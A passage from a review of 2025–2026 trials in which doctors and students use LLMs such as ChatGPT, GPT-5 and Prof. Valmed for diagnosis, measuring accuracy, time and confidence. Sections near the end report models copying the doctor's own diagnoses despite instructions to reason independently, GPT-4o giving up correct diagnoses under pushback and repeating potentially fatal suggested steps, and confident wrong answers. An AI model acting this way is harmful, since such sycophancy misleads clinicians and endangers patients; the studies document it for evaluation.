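Familiarity with the chatbot could also affect speed. In the diagnosis trial, doctors who used ChatGPT more than monthly were 140 seconds faster per case with it (−294 to 13), and the others were 46 seconds faster (−219 to 127), but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether the groups differed. The Pakistani trial does not support the idea that practice saves time. Its doctors had hours of instruction and gained far more accuracy than the Americans, but took almost exactly as long as their control group. The trials therefore give no good reason to expect a reliable time saving on complex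 cases that require a written explanation. A saving is more likely when the chatbot replaces a slow search and the answer is short.

### Short questions and reference works

Ziacchi, Datteri and colleagues (2026) found this with questions about pacemakers and other implanted heart devices, in *Impact of a mobile reference application on the efficiency and accuracy*. They asked 24 physicians and 13 technicians and nurses in Italy and France to look up facts such as whether a given device and lead are safe in an MRI scanner. Each participant answered four questions with manuals and web search, four with ChatGPT, and four with iPacemaker, a commercial app built on manufacturers' documents.

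| Method | Mean time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and web search | 264 s | 56.8% |
| ChatGPT | 56 s | 80.4% |
| Reference app | 53 s | 95.9% |

ChatGPT was much faster than the manuals and more often right, but the app was just as fast and made far fewer errors. ChatGPT's wrong answers were worded as confidently as its right ones, so a careful user would have to check its answers against the manufacturer's documents, which would use up much of the time saved. Everyone used the manuals first, then the app, then ChatGPT, so practice may have improved the results for both digital tools, though it is unlikely to explain a fall in time from more than four minutes to less than one. At least one author was affiliated with the app's maker.

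Clinical questions are usually less clear-cut than device specifications, and the evidence on them is weaker. In *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI*, Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues (2026) tested an answer tool that combines an LLM with live retrieval from curated medical sources. They randomly assigned physicians to the tool or to traditional search without AI, and asked each physician 16 open questions on four cases. Blinded specialists rated the Arkangel group's answers higher for validity (median 2.83 versus 2.46), and the two groups took about the same time. But only 71 of the 202 physicians who started the study finished it. Losing almost two thirds of participants can make randomized groups less comparable, especially if people dropped out for different reasons in each group. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the advantage was no longer statistically significant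 (odds ratio 2.42, interval 0.82 to 7.16).

A much smaller comparison, *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems on Medical Students' Case-Solving Performance*, divided 16 students among clinical guidelines, online repositories and ChatGPT. Students took 41 minutes on one case with guidelines, 45 with repositories and 38 with ChatGPT. These differences were not statistically significant, but with five or six students in each group, only a very large difference would have reached significance.

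No sound controlled study seems to have compared OpenEvidence, an AI answer tool for clinicians, with a reference work such as UpToDate and also measured the time to an answer. In one registered study, *OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice*, residents put a question from their own practice to OpenEvidence, record a conclusion, then consult UpToDate or PubMed and record another. This design can show how often the second source changes their minds, but not which source is faster or more accurate by itself, because every resident has already read OpenEvidence's answer before consulting the second source. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 benchmark that included OpenEvidence and UpToDate's own AI tool, but the benchmark evaluated the systems' output, not clinicians using them.

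A proper comparison would not be hard to run. In *UpToDate versus DynaMed*, researchers in Toronto had 57 residents look up two clinical questions in each of these two conventional reference works, and recorded their accuracy, time and confidence. The residents were equally accurate with both, at about 1.35 correct answers out of 2, but they were two and a half minutes faster with UpToDate and more confident in the answers they found there.

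## Trials on specialist cases that also recorded confidence

Three randomised trials of LLMs recorded accuracy, time and confidence on the same cases, as the Toronto comparison of reference works did. One tested doctors on kidney disease cases, one tested doctors on rheumatology cases, and one tested medical students on rheumatology cases. Access to a model greatly raised accuracy among the doctors in the kidney trial and among the students, but did not raise it among the doctors in the rheumatology trial.

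### The three trials

Johannes Knitza's group at the University of Marburg ran the trial that found no gain, called ALLIANCE, from October 2025 to February 2026. It tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based system that received a European certificate in March 2025 allowing its sale for medical use. ChatGPT has no such certificate. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway worked on three cases from published case reports. The diagnoses were Cogan syndrome (inflammation of the eyes and inner ears), dermatomyositis (inflammation of muscle and skin) and familial Mediterranean fever (an inherited cause of recurrent fever). The Cogan patient was a 61-year-old man with tinnitus, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, so most were in the position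 of a generalist deciding where to refer a puzzling patient.

In *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, each doctor listed up to three diagnoses with a probability for each, first without help and then with it. For help, half of the doctors got Prof. Valmed, and the other half could use anything except LLMs, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

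The kidney trial, REFINe, came from Lille, France. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports on 97 participants with a median age of 38. Three quarters were nephrologists, and about 90% of participants came from France. Each worked online on up to ten difficult cases with open-ended answers. The 44 people in the control arm listed up to three diagnoses per case and had no other resources. The 53 in the assisted arm also made their own list first, then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance and could revise the list. They could not question the model. According to the eligibility rules in ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial*, the researchers expected participants to have medical training but did not formally check it.

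The Marburg group's earlier student trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), randomised 68 students between January and March 2025. The three cases were typical presentations of rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a disease that inflames small blood vessels. Both arms could use books and websites, and nearly everyone used Google. The assisted students first answered with those resources, then consulted GPT-4o and answered again. They had to enter the complete case with a standard prompt, and staff made them repeat this step if they did it incorrectly.

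### Accuracy

| | ALLIANCE | REFINe | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of accuracy | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-1 |
| Assisted arm, before the LLM | 22.2% | 25.4% | 46.1% |
| Assisted arm, after the LLM | 33.3% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Control arm, final answer | 35.0% | 37.2% | 32.4% |
| Time per case, assisted and control | 94 s and 206 s | No significant difference | 505 s and 287 s |

Top-1 accuracy in ALLIANCE rose by 11 points after doctors consulted Prof. Valmed. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy in the control arm rose by 12 points, from 23.3% to 35.0%. The percentages are consistent with arms of 42 and 40 doctors, in which case correct answers rose from 28 to 42 in each arm. Without a control arm, the entire rise would have been attributed to the system.

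Prof. Valmed probably could not have helped much on these cases, since on its own it ranked the right diagnosis first only a third of the time. But the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. With about 120 answers in each arm, the difference of −1.7 points has an interval of roughly −14 to 10, and allowing for clustering would probably widen it. Top-3 accuracy was 49.2% with the system and 39.2% without it, a difference that was also not significant (P = 0.291) but would be useful if real.

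In REFINe, the odds of listing the right diagnosis were 2.8 times as high in the assisted arm (interval 1.5 to 5.2), and top-1 accuracy rose from 33.0% to 51.5%. But the control arm worked from memory, whereas the control doctors in ALLIANCE gained 12 points just from looking things up. Nephrologists working in their own field might gain less from a search, but the 20-point gain in REFINe would probably shrink if the control arm could use UpToDate. Bentegeac and colleagues list the lack of competing resources among the likely reasons for their positive result.

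In REFINe, the assisted arm did worse than the control arm before the suggestions appeared, when both were doing the same task, and the reason is unclear. The right diagnosis was on 25.4% of the assisted arm's first lists and 37.2% of the control arm's. Some of this gap may be chance. The assisted arm was also less experienced, with a median of 10 years compared with 15, and included eight of the 11 trainees. Participants who knew advice was coming may also have put less thought into an answer they could change a minute later. Whatever the reason, the 32-point rise within the assisted arm overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the arms is the better estimate. If the assisted participants were weaker diagnosticians, even that estimate is too low.

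Incomplete participation adds some doubt. The 97 participants were unpaid volunteers, and they completed 556 of a possible 970 cases. The published percentages imply that the assisted arm completed about 268 cases, or roughly five per person, and the control arm about 288, or roughly six and a half per person. The assisted arm had more to do on each case, which may be why its members stopped sooner. Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who completed more than four cases, and again with only those who completed all ten. The odds ratios were higher, at 4.3 and 3.9 respectively, so people who left early did not create the benefit. But participants knew which arm they were in when they decided whether to continue, so the finishers in the two arms may have differed despite randomisation.

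The students show the opposite imbalance. On first answers, when both arms used the same websites and no LLM, the assisted arm got 46.1% right and the control arm 32.4%. About 14 points of the 45-point gap between the arms therefore existed before anyone opened ChatGPT. The 31-point rise within the assisted arm is a more believable estimate of the model's effect, and it is still large. Nobody in the control arm diagnosed granulomatosis with polyangiitis, while 29 of the 34 assisted students did. For lupus, the overall totals imply about 32 right answers with ChatGPT and 14 without. The rheumatoid arthritis case showed no gain, with 18 right answers in the assisted arm and 19 in the control arm.

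### Answers corrected and answers lost

In REFINe, GPT-5's suggestions were right in 178 cases where the participant had first been wrong. Participants corrected 85 of these answers, a RAIR of 48%. In the other 93 cases, they were shown the right diagnosis but did not adopt it. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that recognising a correct suggestion may limit performance more than the model's accuracy does, and these figures support that conclusion. They also mention interview research in which physicians judged a chatbot's output by their own reasoning. A doctor who has already reasoned wrongly will then tend to reject the correction.

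Only one of about 69 right first answers in the assisted arm was lost, which looks small by comparison, but the 69 include answers where GPT-5 was also right, which the RSR leaves out. If GPT-5 was wrong in only seven of the 69, one lost answer would make the RSR 86%, with a very wide interval. REFINe is good evidence that accurate advice seldom does harm, but it provides little evidence about how nephrologists would handle bad advice.

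In the rheumatoid arthritis case, the Marburg students assessed a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms for four months. ChatGPT's first suggestion was usually juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease, and it named rheumatoid arthritis first for only six of the 34 students. Twenty-five students answered correctly before consulting ChatGPT, and 18 did afterwards. The number who chose the juvenile disease rose from one to 13. Two students who had correctly answered rheumatoid arthritis asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile form and then kept their answer.

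This one case accounts for 28 of the 29 wrong first suggestions in the trial. Roemer and colleagues report overreliance of 28% (8 of 29) and underreliance of 11% (8 of 73), but the first figure describes how students responded to a single plausible mistake, not to wrong advice in general. The assisted students beat ChatGPT alone, by 77.5% to 71.6%, because many of them ignored its suggestion on this case. On the other two cases, ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times.

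In exploratory analyses, Knitza's group also reported substantial overreliance and little underreliance in ALLIANCE. The overreliance is less alarming than it sounds. Nearly four fifths of the doctors' first answers were wrong, so many who agreed with a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. The control arm, which had no LLM, made just as many errors.

### Time

ALLIANCE found the clearest time saving of the three trials. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds with conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 112 seconds (P < 0.001). The answers were short, as in the study of questions about pacemakers.

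It is less clear what the 94 seconds covers. Syfrah (2025) lists the registered outcome only as "time spent for diagnosis", which could start when the doctor opens the case or when the doctor turns to the tool. The figure probably covers only the second stage, because 94 seconds is very little time to read a case, estimate probabilities, consult a system, read its reply and estimate them again. If so, the saving per case is still 112 seconds, but it is a smaller share of the work. For example, if the first answer took two minutes in both arms, the totals would be 214 and 326 seconds, a saving of about a third, compared with more than half when calculated from the published figures.

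The error rate per patient was the same in both arms. Yesil Science, a digital health site, argues that faster work without better accuracy only speeds up confident mistakes. Doctors who used the saved time to see more patients would make more mistakes per hour, but their correct diagnoses per hour would rise in the same proportion. A tool that gets a doctor to an equally good answer sooner is useful, provided the doctor still refers the patient when the answer is uncertain.

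The assisted students had to answer each case twice and the control group only once, which probably explains most of the extra 218 seconds. The student result therefore does not show that ChatGPT slows people down. In REFINe, the assisted arm also had an additional step, but the time per case did not differ significantly between the arms (P = 0.213). If the recorded time covers both steps, the assisted participants probably spent less time on their first answers, which would fit their low initial score.

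### Why students cannot stand in for doctors

Researchers often test students because they are easy to recruit, and the Marburg group also had an educational interest in them. But a gain of 31 points in students does not predict a gain in doctors. German medical students are taught little rheumatology, so ChatGPT gave most of them knowledge they had never had. An internist would be more likely to think of granulomatosis with polyangiitis without help, and the model can't add anything when the doctor already has the answer.

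Bad advice may also affect the two groups differently. A doctor who has treated many young adults with rheumatoid arthritis has a reason to distrust ChatGPT's suggestion of a childhood disease, while most students would have to work that out from a definition. But experienced doctors may also dismiss good advice more readily, as many of the nephrologists in REFINe seem to have done. REFINe found no significant difference in benefit by years of experience or by certification, but it had so few trainees that it could have missed one.

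The conditions favoured the model as well. The researchers recruited partly through seminars on digital medicine, and 96% of the students had used LLMs before, whereas 39% of REFINe's participants never used them. Staff made sure that every prompt was complete, a check that doctors on a ward don't have. The cases came from a public teaching site and may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The same researchers had previously tested Ada, an older diagnostic program certified as a medical product, on the same three cases and found no significant improvement in students' accuracy. The gain in the later trial was therefore probably due partly to the LLM itself, and not just to having a diagnostic aid.

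ALLIANCE cannot settle whether the students' result carries over to doctors. The same group ran it in the same specialty, but it tested a different system on rarer diseases. The students' confidence ratings need similar caution. A doctor's confidence can affect care, since one who is 90% sure may start treatment and one who is 50% sure may refer the patient, but students in a voluntary study lose nothing by overstating their confidence.

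### When confidence tracks accuracy

The doctors in ALLIANCE gave their confidence as a percentage, so the formula for overconfidence applies directly. Before they used Prof. Valmed, their confidence averaged 39% and they got 22% of answers right, an overconfidence of 17 points. Afterwards, their confidence was 18 points higher, at 57%, and their accuracy was 11 points higher, at 33%, so their overconfidence had grown to 24 points.

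The control doctors' confidence also exceeded their accuracy, and it also rose after they looked things up. Confidence did not differ significantly between the arms, so the trial does not support MedPage Today's report that Prof. Valmed caused this pattern. Consulting any source seems to have raised doctors' confidence more than it should have, which fits what Westbrook's group found with online search.

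| Group | Top-1 accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE, assisted arm before the LLM | 22.2% | 39% | 17 |
| ALLIANCE, assisted arm after the LLM | 33.3% | 57% | 24 |
| REFINe, control arm | 33.0% | 6 (median) | about 27 |
| REFINe, assisted arm after the LLM | 51.5% | 7 (median) | about 18 |
| Students, control arm | 32.4% | 6.1 out of 10 | 28 |
| Students, assisted arm before the LLM | 46.1% | 5.2 out of 10 | 6 |
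| Students, assisted arm after the LLM | 77.5% | 7.0 out of 10 | −7 |

The REFINe rows are rough because they equate a median rating of 7 with an average confidence of 70%. On that basis, assisted clinicians were more confident than the control arm but less overconfident, because the gap in accuracy was larger than the gap in confidence. The students went from slight overconfidence to slight underconfidence after using ChatGPT. Their control arm was much more overconfident, but most of that difference cannot be due to the model, because the assisted students were already better calibrated when both groups had only websites. The assisted students may have rated their confidence lower on that first attempt because they knew a second was coming.

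After people consulted an LLM, their average confidence was fairly similar across the trials, at 57% to about 70%, while their accuracy ranged from 33% to 78%. Whether they were overconfident therefore depended mostly on their accuracy, which depended on the LLM's advice. ChatGPT and GPT-5 were usually right in their trials, and accuracy largely caught up with confidence among the students and moved closer to it among the nephrologists. Prof. Valmed was usually wrong about the leading diagnosis, but confidence still rose. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people working without an LLM. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than the difficulty does.

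Before they used ChatGPT, students were more likely to be right when they were more confident. If the published coefficients are per point on the ten-point scale, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6 in the assisted arm and 2.4 in the control arm. After ChatGPT use, the figure was 1.03, which means confidence had almost no relationship to correctness. The students' average confidence was then close to their accuracy, but their confidence in individual answers no longer helped identify which ones to check.

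This result comes from 102 answers to three cases, and most of the 23 wrong answers were to the rheumatoid arthritis case. When the same students are compared before and after, the interval for the later coefficient includes the earlier one, so the relationship may have weakened less than it appears. The explanation is still plausible. A student working alone can tell a diagnosis that fits every clinical finding from a guess, and that feeling is some guide to accuracy. ChatGPT gave a likelihood and a short justification for each suggestion, right or wrong, and a student who adopts its diagnosis also adopts the justification.

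The spread of confidence ratings in REFINe supports the same conclusion. In the control arm, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 8, so participants often admitted that they were guessing. In the assisted arm, it ran from 6 to 9. At least three quarters of the assisted answers were therefore rated 6 or higher, but only 57.5% of the lists contained the right diagnosis, so at least one list in six was wrong despite a rating of 6 or higher.

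Confidence is more likely to stay informative when clinicians know enough to test the advice against something other than its wording, as the two students who asked about the age limit did. A study of practising readers of chest imaging offers some support. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, readers with more expertise, and to a lesser extent those with more confidence, were less likely to accept an LLM's wrong suggestions. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones.

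## Trials of when and how the advice is shown

The study of chest imaging readers suggests that the wording of a model's advice can change how people respond to it. Other trials have given every assisted clinician the same model and varied the form of the advice, or whether it came before or after the clinician's own opinion. If these choices matter, a hospital could get better results from a model it already has by changing the software around it, and differences in these choices would help explain why trials of similar models disagree.

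Order could matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers. Doctors who read the model's diagnosis first may stop looking for others, while those who first commit to their own may stick to it, as many of the nephrologists in REFINe seem to have done. A model can also anchor on the doctor's answer if its input includes it.

### Doctor first or model first

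*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors (39 residents and 31 attendings), nearly all in internal medicine, worked on up to six cases in an hour. The cases and the marking scheme came from the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. The model was GPT-4 with custom instructions to act as a collaborator. It listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It could then set its diagnoses beside the doctor's in a table, with the evidence for and against each.

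The 27 doctors in the AI-first arm pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before writing their answers. The 43 in the AI-second arm first answered in full, using conventional resources. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis and the comparison table, and kept or revised their answers.

Average scores were 85% with AI first and 82% with AI second. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller but important difference.

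The paper also compares both arms with a score of 75% for conventional resources, but there was no separate control arm. Everett and colleagues randomised only when each doctor got the model, and the 75% is what doctors in the AI-second arm scored on their first answers. The 6.8-point gain in that arm is therefore a before-and-after change in the same people, and part of it may come from a second look at the case. The AI-first arm's 9.9-point lead over the 75% is a difference between two randomised groups, but the doctors who wrote those first answers knew they could revise them later. This probably did not lower their scores much, since the control doctors in the earlier trial had a median of 74% on the same cases.

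Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the collaborative design, because ordinary GPT-4 had produced no clear improvement on these cases in an earlier trial. A comparison between trials a year apart is weak support for this. In the earlier trial, 32% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, and nobody had shown the earlier group how to paste in the whole case. The earlier trial's confidence interval also extended to 8 points, so it did not rule out a gain of 6.8 points. Testing the effect of the custom instructions would require a trial arm that used ordinary ChatGPT.

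The order made more difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first arm scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of the four available per case. The arms barely differed on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The result is fragile because the researchers used a t-test on individual cases, which ignores clustering by doctor. With three or four cases per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, allowing for clustering would raise the P value from 0.026 to about 0.05.

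Doctors in the AI-second arm answered before and after seeing the advice, so comparing their scores shows what the advice changed. The score for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases the arm completed.) Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point, and some of those may be noise in the grading. Of the changes of two points or more, 29 were rises and one was a fall. Everett and colleagues suggest that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, but their trial could not measure this because doctors in the AI-first arm gave no answer before seeing the advice.

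Doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case with AI first and 688 with AI second, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.11). Six doctors in the AI-second arm had not followed the procedure, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised that arm's average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant, but the full comparison is more reliable because the exclusions came from only one arm. The AI-second arm would be expected to take somewhat longer, since its doctors had to answer twice. The researchers compared times only between the two orders, so the trial does not show whether either is faster than working without the model.

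About 97% of the doctors in both arms agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. They gave this opinion once, at the end of the session, so it cannot show whether their confidence rose more on the cases they got right.

### When the model copies the doctor

Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. The session facilitator noticed that it often seemed not to, so the researchers checked 29 transcripts from each arm, covering two of the six cases. They counted how many of the AI-second doctors' initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list. In the AI-first arm, the model never received those diagnoses, so the overlap there shows how often it would have listed them anyway.

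All three of the doctor's diagnoses were on the model's list in 14 of 29 AI-second cases (48%) and one of 29 AI-first cases (3%). For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The sample is small and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but the difference in diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance. An LLM generates its reply from all the text in the conversation, including any part it has been told to disregard.

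Agreement from such a model is poor evidence that the doctor is right. A doctor who lists three diagnoses and sees the same three in the reply may feel reassured, although the model might have listed others if it had received only the case. Doctors in the AI-second arm were also less likely to question the model further. In that arm, 14 of 43 entered only the required text, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first arm. All 14 still changed some of their answers.

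*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, measured the effect without any doctors. It tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, first with the case alone and then with a scripted clinician's opinion added. On average, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the right diagnosis after an expert opinion that included it, though some of that increase came from models simply repeating the opinion, and 5.4 points less likely after a flawed opinion that omitted it.

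Results varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after the flawed opinion, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Clinicians had also rated next steps in the flawed opinions by potential for harm. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and 30% in more than half of the runs.

Models that are harder to mislead can also be harder to correct. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one 97% of the time, and it accepted every correction of a wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted only about 27% of corrections. The copying in the trial by Everett and colleagues may therefore be less of a problem with newer models, but these models may more often reject valid corrections.

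A change to the prompt also helped. With the flawed opinion in the prompt, GPT-5 without extended reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 65.1% of runs, down from 75.5%. Adding a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning closed this gap and kept the benefit of expert opinions, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking a compliant model for its own list of diagnoses before telling it anything about the doctor's thinking.

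### Three formats for a diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the form of the advice instead of its timing. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the answer in free text, which made 2,020 assessments. The control group had no model. The other three groups saw advice that GPT-4 had generated beforehand, in one of three formats:

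- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, about 60 words long
- a differential diagnosis of five conditions in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- a chain of thought, which is a step-by-step account of the reasoning towards one diagnosis

| Format | Advice correct | Gain over control, in points | Radiologists who gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
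| List of five | 65% (first), 80% (any) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Only the step-by-step format produced a clear gain, and it beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that radiologists who can follow the reasoning are better at spotting the model's mistakes.

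The figures for wrong advice support only part of that conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis far less often than those who saw a list, but no less often than those who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. The list therefore seems to have caused the extra errors. The paper's explanation is plausible: five named conditions look like a complete set, so a radiologist may choose among them instead of asking what is missing. This explanation is based on psychological research into how people judge the completeness of diagrams of possible faults. When the advice was right, most radiologists followed it in every format.

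Changing the format also changed the advice. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and tumours throughout her body, had melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step output named metastatic ocular melanoma, while the list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not mention melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the step-by-step output may simply have received a better answer.

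Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the accuracy of the advice in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did best with the step-by-step format. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the format had no significant effect. The control group got 77.6% of these cases right, so they were fairly easy and left little room for the formats to differ. But this comparison is the closest the experiment comes to showing the same advice in different forms. The results suggest that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped the radiologists, at least partly because it produced better diagnoses.

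The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not find the best one by asking its doctors which they liked. Another option is to show doctors how far they can trust the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of this idea with 72 doctors trained in AI. The registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences specifies that the advice comes with a statement of the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

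### Advice during the consultation

In all these experiments the case was complete before the model gave any advice. In a consultation, the doctor has to get the facts by questioning the patient, and advice that arrives partway through can change the next question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice given during consultations with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which GPT-4o voiced from a set of 40 deliberately difficult scripts.

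The researchers randomised each consultation separately, so every doctor worked in both conditions. In 140 consultations, a commercial assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, with suggested questions and examinations. The assistant used GPT-4o, a smaller version of GPT-4o and a library of clinical guidelines. In the other 120 consultations, the doctor saw no advice. Doctors could not consult reference works in either condition, so those without advice worked from memory. The trial did not test advice given only at the end of the consultation, so it cannot show whether live advice is better.

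Adjusted top-3 accuracy was 74.6% with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). Top-1 accuracy was 57.0% with it and 47.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance (−1.0 to 20.1). Consultations took an average of 364 seconds with the assistant and 329 without, an increase of 10.7%. The benefit appeared to be concentrated in the harder half of the cases, at 44 points in the hardest quarter and 31 in the next, while doctors did slightly worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter. This pattern is partly a result of how the researchers defined difficulty. They classed a case as hard if unassisted doctors had got it wrong, and there were only about three unassisted attempts per case. A case that three doctors happened to miss would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would look good on it by comparison.

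The design's best feature is its measure of overreliance. The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, so the researchers knew what it would have displayed. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not see it. Most of the apparent overreliance was therefore error that doctors also made without seeing the advice. Spitzer and colleagues did not separate out such errors in their figures for wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 17.0 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the trial suggests overreliance but does not establish it.

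In the same counts, when the main suggestion was right, doctors who could see it gave that diagnosis first in 73 of 89 consultations (82%), compared with 47 of 73 (64%) for doctors who could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore increased agreement by about 17 percentage points whether it was right or wrong. On these rough figures, the doctors followed the assistant's suggestions more often without distinguishing good ones from bad, and they benefited because the suggestions were right more often than not.

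One of the three authors works at Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and supplied its licence. As safeguards, three independent doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which study condition they came from, and the data are public. However, the results changed between versions. The abstract that Cusacovich and colleagues submitted in June 2026 gave accuracies of 82.6% and 67.3%, a larger gain, and reported a statistically significant overreliance effect (P = 0.02). The version published in September has smaller accuracy figures and P = 0.09 for overreliance. Both versions describe the same 260 consultations, so neither result should carry much weight until independent researchers repeat the trial.

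### Who should go first

The argument for asking the doctor first is that two independent opinions carry more information than one. The counts from the unassisted consultations in Madrid imply that the doctor's first diagnosis was right in 47 of the 66 consultations where it matched the model's hidden suggestion (71%), but in only 14 of the 54 where it did not (26%). Software that compared the two after the doctor had committed to an answer could have flagged 40 of the 59 wrong first diagnoses for review. It would also have flagged the 14 correct diagnoses that differed from the model's suggestion, and missed the 19 errors that doctor and model shared.

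Answering before seeing the advice also keeps doctors in the habit of reasoning for themselves. Some already do this. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainees in German general practice, participants typically formed their own view and then used an LLM to check it. One said they took inspiration from it but did not let it persuade them.

Everett and colleagues, however, found that doctors who saw the model's advice first made somewhat better decisions and were probably no slower. These doctors had not yet given an answer that they might defend or the model might copy. Busy doctors are also unlikely to write out an assessment both before and after seeing the advice. Older research is mixed. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped more before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, while Everett and colleagues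 cite radiology studies in which advice shown first had an anchoring effect.

The effect of order depends largely on how accurate the model is. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored at least as high as either arm, so an order that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Following a model that was often wrong would lower them. The advantage on actionable decisions therefore supports showing a strong model's advice first on cases like these, but it is a poor guide to results with unfamiliar diseases or weaker models.

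To keep the doctor's diagnosis from influencing the model's answer, the software can send the model only the facts of the case, hide the reply until the doctor has entered a diagnosis, and then show both. REFINe used a similar design, and its participants rarely abandoned a correct answer but often rejected a correction. No trial seems to have compared this design with showing the same model's advice first, which would be the fairest test of whether the doctor's independent answer is worth the extra time.

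## Studies that record a clinician's answer before and after advice

In three studies, each clinician answered a case, saw advice from a language model and then answered again, with no separate unassisted group. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on dermatology questions, 18 on a case of a patient with chest pain and 26 on cases of rare orthopaedic diseases.

In a study of this kind, the gain is the difference between two counts:

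Gain = (answers corrected − answers lost) ÷ all answers

A hospital would want to know whether a net gain of 87 correct answers came from 87 corrections and no new errors, or from 300 corrections and 213 new errors.

Besides giving clinicians a second look at the case, these studies show them advice on every case, including those where they would never have asked for it. In practice, doctors who are sure of their answer may not consult a chatbot, so advice would probably correct fewer wrong answers and also turn fewer right answers into wrong ones. These studies cannot show which of the two would fall more. Most of the clinicians also received a fixed reply, so the results don't reflect how well they ask questions or what they could learn by following up.

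### Dermatology questions with cited sources

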